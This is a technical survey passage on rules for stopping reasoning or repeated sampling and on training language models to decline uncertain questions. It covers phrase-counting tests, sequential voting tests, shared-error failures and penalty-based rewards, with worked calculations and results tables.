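The first rule asks whether uncertainty phrases are coming faster than usual. A renewal process is a series of events separated by independent random gaps that all follow the same distribution. The designer measures the gaps between phrases in the calibration chains and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. After t tokens, a well-posed question should have produced about t/μ phrases. If N is the actual number, the test statistic is

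Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

which approximately follows a standard normal distribution when t is large. The rule halts the chain if Z is too high.

Suppose the gaps between phrases have a mean and a standard deviation of 200 tokens. After 1,000 tokens, the expected count is 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.24. If the rule makes ten checks and the overall rate of false halts is to stay at 5%, each check can have a false-halt rate of only 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%, which corresponds to a Z of 2.57. The rule therefore lets the model continue at ten phrases, where Z is 2.24, and halts it at eleven, where Z is 2.68.

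The 5% limit is approximate here because neither the gaps between phrases in a real chain nor the successive checks are independent. The designer also can't know in advance how many checks a chain will need. Xie and colleagues base the number on the median length of the calibration chains, although longer chains get more checks than that. In their tests, using the 25th or 75th percentile instead changed the average rate of false halts by less than half a percentage point.

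### The conformal threshold

The second rule, which Xie and colleagues call Maxwise, makes no assumption about the gaps. At each check, it divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. For every calibration chain, the designer records the highest density at any check. With n chains and a false-halt limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these maximums, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

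and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration chains and a limit of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum.

The chance of a false halt is at most 5% if a new well-posed question comes from the same source as the calibration questions. Its maximum is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 maximums, and it is above the threshold only if it ranks in the top five. The rule needs no correction for repeated checks, because each maximum already covers every check in its chain.

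The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 chains, the true rate could range from about 2% to nearly 10%, depending on the set. More chains narrow this range. With fewer than 19 chains, k is larger than n, so there is no valid threshold and the rule never halts a chain.

### Results on 12 models

Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on grade-school maths problems, with a limit of 5%, and tested them on four sets of maths questions. The table shows averages over 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Power is the share of ill-posed questions on which the rule halts the model.

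| Questions | Rule | False halts | Power | Tokens saved on ill-posed questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-MC (grade-school problems with a key quantity removed) | renewal | 3.8% | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| | conformal | 5.4% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| UMWP (short arithmetic problems with various flaws) | renewal | 2.9% | 46.8% | 38.3% |
| | conformal | 5.5% | 48.7% | 41.1% |
| MiP (competition problems with a missing premise) | renewal | 1.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% |
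| | conformal | 3.2% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions with the context removed) | renewal | 0.8% | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| | conformal | 2.6% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

Without a stopping rule, the models declined on average at most 9% of the ill-posed questions in any set. Power was lowest on UMWP, partly because many of the chains on that set ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

Results vary widely between models. On UMWP, the conformal rule wrongly halted MiMo-7B on 14% of well-posed questions, and it halted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on only 4% of ill-posed ones. A designer therefore can't assume that the average results apply to a new model.

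Phrase counts worked better on unfamiliar questions than other signals did. When Xie and colleagues applied the same conformal procedure to DEER's confidence score, false halts rose to 16.7% on MiP and 20.2% on MMLU. A probe trained to detect ill-posed questions did worse. With Qwen3-14B, it caught about 95% of the ill-posed questions in those two sets but also halted the model on about 40% of the well-posed ones. The probe was trained on the same grade-school problems that supplied the phrases, and some of what it learned apparently applied only to them.

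The rules were less effective on science. On GPQA, the renewal test had a power of 24.9% and the conformal rule 32.4%, with false halt rates of 1.4% and 2.6%. Deleting the context doesn't always make a science question unanswerable, because a model may work out the answer from the options. GPT-5.4 Pro judged 7 of 50 shortened GPQA questions to be answerable. On the other 43, power was only slightly higher, at 27.5% and 36.2%, so answerable questions explain little of the drop. Models may express uncertainty about science in different words, or less often.

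The replays by Nguyen and colleagues are an independent check on false halts. On maths, science, code and factual questions, a version of the phrase-counting method never lowered a model's accuracy by more than half a point compared with full reasoning. Every question had a reference answer, so the replays don't measure how well the method detects missing information.

### What the guarantee leaves out

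The conformal guarantee limits how often the rule halts the model on well-posed questions like those used for calibration, but not how many of the remaining answers are wrong. If a model recalls a formula incorrectly and uses no uncertainty phrases in its chain, the rule lets the wrong answer through.

Suppose a model receives 800 well-posed questions and 200 ill-posed ones. Without the rule, it would answer 75% of the well-posed questions correctly and all of the ill-posed ones wrongly. The rule has a false-halt rate of 5% and a power of 70%, and its false halts are unrelated to whether the model would have been right.

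| | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 820 |
| Right answers | 600 | 570 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 250 |
| Selective accuracy | 60% | 69.5% |
| Payoff per question, λ = 3 and d = 0 | −0.60 | −0.18 |

The rule meets its 5% limit and removes 150 wrong answers, but the system still loses on average. To do better, the system would need a second rule that estimates whether its answers to well-posed questions are right.

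The benefit also depends on how common ill-posed questions are. If 20 of the 1,000 questions were ill-posed, the same rule would halt the model on 14 of them and on 49 well-posed ones, so most of the halts would be on well-posed questions. A lower limit on the rate of false halts would help, but the rule would then catch fewer ill-posed questions.

A rule that halts the reasoning does not by itself make the system decline. Xie and colleagues leave the next step to the designer, who can have the system say "I don't know", ask for the missing information or summarise what is unclear. If the software instead asks the model for its answer, the model may keep reasoning or make an answer up, as some models did when researchers cut off their reasoning on unanswerable maths problems. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after very early stops,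 but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. A fixed reply from the software avoids both problems.

### Choosing between the rules

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares stopping rules by the inputs they use and whether they control risk. DEER, for example, uses output probabilities and does not control risk. For a system that can decline, the available labels also matter.

| Rule | Access needed | Data needed | Ways to stop early |
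| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEER | token probabilities and a way to interrupt the chain | none to run it, but answers marked right or wrong to check its threshold | answer |
| Value-thresholding | hidden states at every token | complete chains marked right or wrong | decline |
| Renewal test | text of the chain as the model writes it | chains on well-posed questions | decline or ask |
| Conformal threshold | text of the chain as the model writes it | chains on well-posed questions, at least 19 for a 5% limit | decline or ask |

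DEER is the easiest to add to an open model and suits work where errors do little harm and the model can answer most of the questions. Its threshold needs checking on each new model because DEER lost so much accuracy in the replays.

Value-thresholding is most directly connected to the payoffs, because it estimates whether the final answer will be right. It is the best candidate where the operator runs the model and can mark thousands of answers automatically, as in maths or programming. It needs a lower threshold during the chain, to allow for the value of waiting, and it needs new tests on long-reasoning models.

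Phrase counting is the only one of these methods that works with a commercial model whose full reasoning is visible but whose internal values are hidden. It suits services where users often omit information they can supply when asked. The conformal threshold is the better choice if the calibration questions closely resemble the real ones, because its limit on false halts is then exact enough to rely on. The renewal test had slightly less power in the experiments but produced fewer false halts on all four sets of maths questions, so it is a better fit when avoiding needless interruptions is a priority.

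An operator with full access can combine these rules. Phrase counts can trigger a request for missing information, a value estimate can stop hopeless work on well-posed questions, and a recalibrated trial answer can stop a chain that has already reached its answer. Each extra rule adds false halts, so the designer has to measure the combined false-halt rate on the same chains. If the service shows neither the chain nor the token probabilities, none of these rules can run, and the designer can use only the finished answers.

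## Rules for stopping repeated sampling

A system with access only to a model's finished answers can still measure how well they agree. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, has the model attempt the same question several times, each with a fresh chain of thought, and returns the most common answer. Published results often use 40 or 64 attempts per question, as Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *ConSol*. Most questions need far fewer, so researchers have built rules that stop sampling once the answers agree clearly enough. A few can also decline to answer if the attempts remain divided.

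Repeated sampling suits Wald's test better than a single chain does because, given the question, each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution of answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They took votes that had settled on a wrong answer and simulated how much independent votes with the same preferences would agree. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions but only 59% to 78% on contest maths. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the shortfall may not be due to the model.

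### The test with two leading answers

Suppose a question has two leading answers, A and B, and the model gives one of them in 60% of its attempts and the other in 40%. The designer wants to pick the more common one with an error rate of 5%, so the test stops when the odds for either answer reach 19 to 1. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. A lead of seven votes gives odds of about 17.1 to 1 and a lead of eight gives about 25.6 to 1, so the test stops when one answer is eight votes ahead. Only the lead matters, so 8–0 and 28–20 both give a 96% probability that the leading answer is the more common one.

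The lead grows by 0.2 per vote on average, and the test takes about 37 votes. If the model is split evenly, the test still ends with a verdict, but it takes 64 votes on average and either answer is equally likely to win. The rule therefore uses the most votes on questions where the model favors neither answer.

Capping the number of votes, and declining if the cap is reached without a decision, leads to declining on many of these toss-ups. The table assumes that half the questions split 60:40, with the more common answer always true, and half split 50:50, with one of the two answers true. Payoffs use λ = 3 and d = 0, with no deduction for the votes taken.

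| Cap on votes | 60:40 questions answered | Toss-ups answered | Payoff per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30% | 16% | +0.05 |
| 40 | 68% | 42% | +0.08 |
| 64 | 88% | 64% | +0.05 |
| 100 | 97% | 82% | 0.00 |
| none | 100% | 100% | −0.08 |

A cap of 40 votes removes 58% of the toss-ups, but also removes 32% of the questions that the test would otherwise have answered with 96% accuracy. Without a cap, the rule loses on average, even under assumptions that favour it. The cap has little effect on questions with a clear favourite, because the test needs only about ten votes at a 90:10 split.

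### Rules that save samples

Adaptive-Consistency (2023) was an early rule of this kind. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) restates its criterion. If the top two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the leader's true share of those votes has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops once the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the rule continues after a 3–0 vote (93.75%) and stops after 4–0 (96.9%). Lee and colleagues object that the rule doesn't correct for checking the votes repeatedly. When two answers are equally likely, the first four votes agree 12.5% of the time, so the false-lead rate already exceeds 5% at the fourth vote, the first point at which the rule can stop.

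ConSol applies Wald's test to the top two answers. On three sets of questions, it used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than making 40 attempts per question, while Adaptive-Consistency used 48% to 83% fewer. Accuracy was usually within two percentage points of the vote over all 40 attempts. The exception was a 30-problem contest, where one model solved 80% instead of 70%, a difference of three problems.

ConSol's statistical guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. The method tests an even split against a share of 50.01%, so one vote changes the likelihood ratio by only 0.02%, and Lee and colleagues set the upper threshold at about 1.0005. By that arithmetic, the rule stops whenever one answer is three votes ahead. In a published example from a variant of the rule, sampling ended after about 60 attempts, when the leading answer had nine votes and the next answers had six each. When answers split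 60:40, stopping at a three-vote lead picks the more common answer only 77% of the time, and when they split evenly, one answer always reaches that lead eventually. The method works because most questions are much less evenly divided.

The design also includes a lower threshold for concluding that no answer dominates. This would be a natural point to decline, but the algorithm returns the leading answer whichever threshold it reaches. With the published settings, Wald's version can't reach the lower threshold within its limit of 256 samples, because the leader always has at least as many votes as the runner-up.

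### Guarantees at any stopping time

Some 2026 work provides a guarantee that holds however often the system looks. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test whether one target answer is the model's single most common answer. Their method treats each vote as a bet at fair odds. Starting from 1, it multiplies its stake by 1 + b for a vote for the target and by 1 − b for a vote for a rival, where b is the fraction it bets, so the stake after any number of votes is

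(1 + b)^(votes for the target) × (1 − b)^(votes for the rival)

If the target is no more common than the rival, this stake does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then gives it at most a 1 in 60 chance of ever reaching 60. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* applies the same inequality within a single chain. CITE averages the stake over several values of b and requires the average to reach 60 against the runner-up. The 1 in 60 chance of error uses a third of an overall error allowance of 5%.

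The rest of the allowance covers answers that haven't appeared yet. By CITE's formula, an unseen answer could still have a share of up to about 35% after 12 votes, so CITE also keeps sampling until its lower bound on the target's share is above that limit. An earlier certificate from 2025 also requires the leading answer to outweigh the long tail of other answers. In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the target in 93% of runs within 512 samples, while the earlier method did so in at most 0.2% within 2,048. On emergency-room questions, where one model's answers were highly concentrated, CITE needed about 12 samples.

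The designer must name the target before the test begins, for example by taking the leading answer from a few preliminary attempts and then restarting the count. CITE can stop only by certifying the target, so a system that uses it still needs a cap on attempts, after which the system declines.

### A rule that can refuse

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes declining in its stopping rule. After each attempt, it subtracts a margin for chance from the gap between the shares of the top two answers. If the result reaches a set level (0.3 in the tests on real questions), BARS keeps sampling until the same answer has come up several times in a row, then returns the most common answer overall. If the result stays below that level, BARS declines to answer, unless a formula shows that the remaining budget would be enough to settle the vote.

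They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 80 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and 80 harder ones (MATH), with at most 16 attempts per problem. We can use the published percentages to calculate the total scores under two error penalties, with nothing deducted for attempts.

| Questions | Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
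| GSM8K | majority of 16 | 80 | 71 | 9 | 62 | 44 |
| GSM8K | BARS | 65 | 61 | 4 | 57 | 49 |
| MATH | majority of 16 | 80 | 59 | 21 | 38 | −4 |
| MATH | BARS | 40 | 33 | 7 | 26 | 12 |

BARS used 6.2 attempts per question on GSM8K and 7.8 on MATH. It refused 55 questions across both sets, and a majority vote over 16 attempts would have been right on 36 of them, about 65%. Declining them is therefore better than answering at λ = 3, where the threshold is 75%, but not at λ = 1. These counts contradict the paper's summary, which describes the refused MATH questions as ones the model can't solve. With 80 questions in each set, the gains in selective accuracy are within the margin of error.

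This was the practical version of the rule, which has no proven error rate. Liu and colleagues also prove error bounds for a certified version, but it needs about 2,000 samples before it can begin to accept an answer that leads by 40 percentage points, and about 200 for a lead of 80 points. They prove that some of this sampling is unavoidable. The number of votes needed to certify a leader between two answers grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the votes needed.

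### Agreement on a wrong answer

Votes show only which answer the model gives most often. If a misconception leads it to give the same wrong answer every time, the vote is unanimous and the rule stops early with high confidence. The independence of the attempts makes Wald's calculation valid, but it doesn't prevent this failure, because every attempt uses the same model weights and is subject to the same errors.

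In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often unanimous votes are wrong in medicine, using eight attempts per question from Qwen3-8B. The test in the worked example would stop sampling at an 8–0 vote. On MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, 59% of votes were unanimous and 13.4% of those were wrong. On the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA, 29% were unanimous and 79.0% of those were wrong. At λ = 3, the average score for answering a unanimous question would be 0.46 on MedQA and −2.16 on MedXpertQA.

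Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if it appeared in the model's default answer and all 15 further samples. In nine models from two families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with model size, while other errors became much rarer. Measuring disagreement between samples did not separate self-consistent errors from right answers (AUROC 0.36 to 0.54). This is nearly inevitable because the definition selects errors with no disagreement. It is more informative that probes of the model's hidden states also did worse on these errors than on others.

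Adding votes from a different model helps if its misconceptions differ. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues cite a study of over 350 models in which two models agreed 60% of the time when both erred. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' responses and estimated that the whole panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Mixing leading commercial models with open ones gave the most independent information, so a designer adding a second model should choose one from a different developer.

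Agreement among attempts is less informative once the model has seen its earlier answers. In the system that Wang and colleagues studied, the model answered each question eight times. If the answers differed, it tried again with its earlier answers and retrieved documents in view, until all eight attempts agreed or eight rounds had passed. Agreement in the first round predicted correctness on MedQA with an AUROC of 0.677, but agreement at the end had an AUROC of 0.512. By then nearly every vote was unanimous, partly because the model had been prompted to converge. Votes that became unanimous in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time. A rule for declining should therefore use the first-round votes, which are independent.

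### Learning what agreement is worth

The usual reply to this objection is that vote share only has to be related to the probability of being right, and the designer can measure that relation. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that vote share tracks accuracy well on maths and trivia. The designer can turn the final vote into a probability by isotonic regression on held-out questions. If unanimous answers are right 87% of the time, as on MedQA, the system assigns an 8–0 vote an 87% probability of being right rather than near certainty, so the estimate includes the effect of shared errors. The regression should take account of the number of votes as well as the lead, because 8–0 and 28–20 are equivalent only under the test's assumptions.

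This reply holds as long as new questions resemble the held-out ones. A curve fitted on MedQA would give unanimous answers on MedXpertQA an 87% chance of being correct, but only 21% are, and the votes alone would not show the error.

Even with suitable questions, a good threshold may not exist. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) used half of its questions to look for a vote share above which a model's database queries would be wrong at most 20%, 30% or 40% of the time. No vote share met any of these limits, because even the queries with the most agreement were wrong too often. Combining several signals did produce a usable threshold. With a limit of 30%, this method answered 27% of the questions and was wrong on 24% of those.

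Calibration also can't separate questions that have the same vote share. Ten attempts can produce only 11 shares, and a unanimous vote is the highest. In tests on multiple-choice questions about videos, *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) found that selective accuracy based on ten votes levelled off near 72%. The margin between option scores in a single pass could still rank the unanimous questions. With this margin, the system answered about twice as many questions under the same error limit, using a tenth of the compute.

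When a model's sampled answers all agreed, Wang and colleagues tested the shared answer by retrieving documents that might support a different option and having the model answer eight more times with those documents. The majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones, depending on the question set. Most wrong answers stayed the same, so an unchanged answer is only modest evidence of being right. They combined this result with a measure of how well the eight explanations supported one another, and used held-out questions to set a threshold so that at most 15% of accepted answers should be wrong. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those. With more held-out questions from the same source, it could answer 89%. When they pooled held-out questions from two medical sets, no threshold passed the test for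 the 15% limit.

### Training the vote into the model

Voting takes a lot of computation, but a model can learn to predict its result. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each training question and had the model rate its confidence in each one. They scored each answer by its share of the total confidence. If three responses give 12, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one gives 15 with 0.6, the answer 12 scores 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. The model learns to output that score after a single response. Training doesn't require known correct answers because the scores come from the model's own responses.

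For Llama-3.1-8B, calibration error on GSM8K fell from 0.137 to 0.038. On maths questions unlike those in the training data, a small distilled model's calibration error fell from 0.132 to 0.043, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.79 to 0.66. For a system that has to decide which questions to decline, the drop in AUROC outweighs the better calibration.

Huang and colleagues stop sampling as soon as one response's confidence score is high enough. On the same maths questions, with an average of 16 responses, this rule got 83.6% right with Llama, compared with 81.0% for picking the most confident of 16. Using the untrained model's confidence on the same responses gave 83.4%, so most of the gain came from the stopping rule. Because the training relies on voting, a misconception that wins the vote becomes a confident answer later, so the designer still has to check the score against questions with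 known answers.

### Sampling or a longer chain

Repeated sampling has two advantages over a single chain as a basis for declining. It needs no access to the chain, token probabilities or hidden states, and its votes are close enough to independent for the classical guarantees to apply to the model's preference. But it needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two essays or programs may agree in substance without matching, and grouping them by substance can introduce errors.

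The rule in *Knowing When to Quit* could decline grade-school problems after about a sentence of reasoning, whereas a voting rule has to finish several whole chains before it can detect that they disagree. With a cap of 40 chains, a voting rule uses all 40 on every question it declines. Declined questions therefore take the least computation under a rule that stops a chain early and the most under one that counts votes, although the voting rule's chains can run at the same time if speed matters more than computation.

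More votes also can't produce an answer that the model rarely reaches. If a problem takes 8,000 tokens of working and each attempt stops at 2,000, most attempts will fail, and extra ones only give a better estimate of how the failures are distributed. A longer chain might solve the problem. When the model has forgotten a fact, extra reasoning seldom finds it, but scattered votes can show that the model is guessing. Sampling is therefore the better first choice for deciding whether to decline a short factual question. For problems that the model can work out, it is better to start with a longer chain and add a few complete attempts at the end if the answer is still in doubt.

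This advice is based on how the methods work, not on a direct comparison between them. *Knowing When to Quit* compares its rule with others that judge a single attempt, and Liu and colleagues compare BARS with other ways of sampling. A designer who can use either method should therefore test both on the same questions with the same total number of tokens.

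## Training models to decline

The stopping rules in the last two sections determine when a model should stop without changing the model. A developer who controls the training can instead change the model by giving declining its own value in the reward.

### What a model learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts each training question several times. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question, gets three right and five wrong, and declines twice. A right answer earns 1 and declining earns 0. The table shows how far the score for each kind of attempt is from the group's average.

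| Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| −1 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| −3 | −1.2 | +2.2 | −1.8 | +1.2 |

With no penalty for errors, training discourages declining exactly as much as it discourages a wrong answer, so guessing always pays.

With a penalty for wrong answers, the same reward can encourage or discourage declining. If the model answers correctly six times, answers wrongly twice and declines twice, the average reward at λ = 1 is 0.4, so training discourages declining. At λ = 3 the average is 0 and training is neutral, because the model's accuracy when it answers, six out of eight, equals the 75% threshold for that penalty. In general, answering gives a higher expected reward than declining only when the probability of being right is above the one-shot threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

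### Benchmarks that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to the tests that developers use to compare models. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and traces them to two stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. For these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong.

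Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about such facts, but developers want high benchmark scores. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for declining. Under this grading, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Training rewards have the same fault. Kirichenko and colleagues saw models decline less after a training stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers.

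They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt these targets, since adding one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. Stating the target also means that one model could be the best at every target, whereas an unstated penalty makes each developer guess which target to aim for.

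Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that three outcomes are too few. A date that is off by a day receives the same penalty as a dangerous dose, and a request for missing information scores no higher than "I don't know".

Hallucination may also have causes that new scoring can't remove. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two accounts that complement the one from Kalai and colleagues. One rests on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can still avoid errors by declining, like a table of known answers that returns "I don't know" for everything else. The other account attributes hallucination to human raters, who tend to favour responses that agree with them. Their preferences shape later training, and new benchmark scoring would not remove that pressure.

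A more practical worry is that models may ignore the stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they could say "I don't know" and that a wrong answer would lose points, with the penalty varied from 1 to 100. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, almost regardless of the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a 10% error rate gives an average net loss of about nine points per question.

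Models can still have a threshold of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o declined more often when its confidence was lower, without any instruction about a threshold. It was as likely to decline as to answer at about 77% confidence, which would be the right threshold for an error penalty of about 3.3. The difficulty is getting a model to change its threshold when the penalty changes. Kalai and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody had trained these models to do that, and that their proposal would give developers a reason to.

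### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained six versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The versions differed mainly in the error penalty, which ranged from 0 to 20. The version with no penalty almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The versions with penalties of 1 to 5 declined 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones.

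No version was best for every use. Readers can calculate the scores at other penalties from the published scores at 0 and 20, because a model's average payoff falls linearly as the penalty rises.

| Penalty in use | Trained with λ = 0 | Trained with λ = 5 | Trained with λ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.66 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 | about 0 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.63 | about 0 |
| 20 | −2.36 | 0.55 | about 0 |

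The version trained with λ = 5 scores higher than the one trained without a penalty once the real penalty exceeds about 1.2. Training with too high a penalty makes the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly, but too low a penalty can do far more damage. The version trained with λ = 20, however, declined everything.

The versions can also run in a cascade. The most cautious one attempts the puzzle first, and whenever a version declines, the next most cautious one tries. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme that reruns the λ = 1 version each time it declines, for up to 64 attempts. The payoffs below do not account for the computation used.

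| System | Right | Wrong | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, λ = 0 version, up to 64 attempts | 88% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| Cascade of five versions | 88.1% | 11.5% | 0.77 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| λ = 1 version, asked once | 77.5% | at most 3% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| λ = 1 version, asked again after declining | 92.5% | at most 7% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

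The cascade does as well as the majority vote with only 2.2 attempts per puzzle on average. But its last member never declines, so it guesses on the puzzles that every cautious version has declined. At λ = 3, a single attempt by the λ = 1 version scores higher than the cascade. A designer could keep most of the reduction in attempts by leaving out the versions trained with penalties below the actual penalty and sending any puzzles still unanswered to a person.

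Asking again has a similar weakness, because one confident attempt out of 64 is enough to produce an answer. It changed declines into answers on about 19% of the puzzles, and roughly 79% of those answers were right. That accuracy is barely high enough to justify answering at λ = 3 and too low at λ = 9, where the threshold is 90%.

### Three-valued rewards for factual questions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Another language model graded the answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it could also read retrieved documents. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on questions it never gets right in repeated attempts.

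| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Payoff, λ = 1 | Payoff, λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | +0.05 | −0.82 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | +0.15 | −0.51 |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | +0.21 | −0.58 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | +0.37 | −0.02 |

Compared with rewarding only right answers, the three-valued reward lowered the rate of right answers by 3.7 points and the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 points. Even so, the model would score slightly better at λ = 3 by declining every question.

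Wei and colleagues also tried giving declining a reward of 0.5 or −0.5 during training and concluded that 0 works best. But their main score gives declining a value of 0, so it favours training with a reward of 0. If declining were worth 0.5 to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would do better, with an average payoff of 0.52 against 0.49. A better conclusion is that training should use the payoffs the system will face in use.

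Larger models gained less because they started with higher payoffs. On CRAG, the payoff at λ = 1 rose from 0.29 to 0.40 for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 0.32 to 0.41 for one with 70 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.30 across four sets of questions, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5. Leading models have since changed a good deal. GPT-6 Astra guesses less than GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but comparing the two doesn't show which training methods were responsible.

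### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train a model to state its confidence and have software decline when that confidence is below the threshold. The reward then needs to use a proper scoring rule, under which the model gets its best average score by stating the true probability.

The Brier score, which squares the gap between stated confidence and result, is proper. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and stating either 50% or 90% gives 0.25. Without the squaring, stating 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so the rule would not be proper and the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

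A model trained on the Brier score alone could cheat by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, for a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. If q is the stated confidence, their method, RLCR, gives a reward of

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

If the answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q = p, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. The logarithmic score is also proper but would not work here because, with a point added for a right answer, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.07, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would score 0.

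Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training. The table compares sources of confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
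| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, a model's stated confidence is useless for choosing which questions to decline. Token probabilities rank answers slightly better than RLCR on HotpotQA, and recalibrating these probabilities on held-out questions could remove much of their calibration error. RLCR's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar questions, though its calibration error of 0.21 is still too large for a reliable threshold. On maths, the separate classifier ranks answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

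### One model for every penalty

RLCR's reward can be derived from the error penalty. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a model state a confidence q, and software gives the model's answer only if q is at least the target t. They rescale the payoffs so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 2t − 1, which leaves the threshold at t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the payoff is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is RLCR's reward, so a model trained to maximise it is trained for every error penalty at once.

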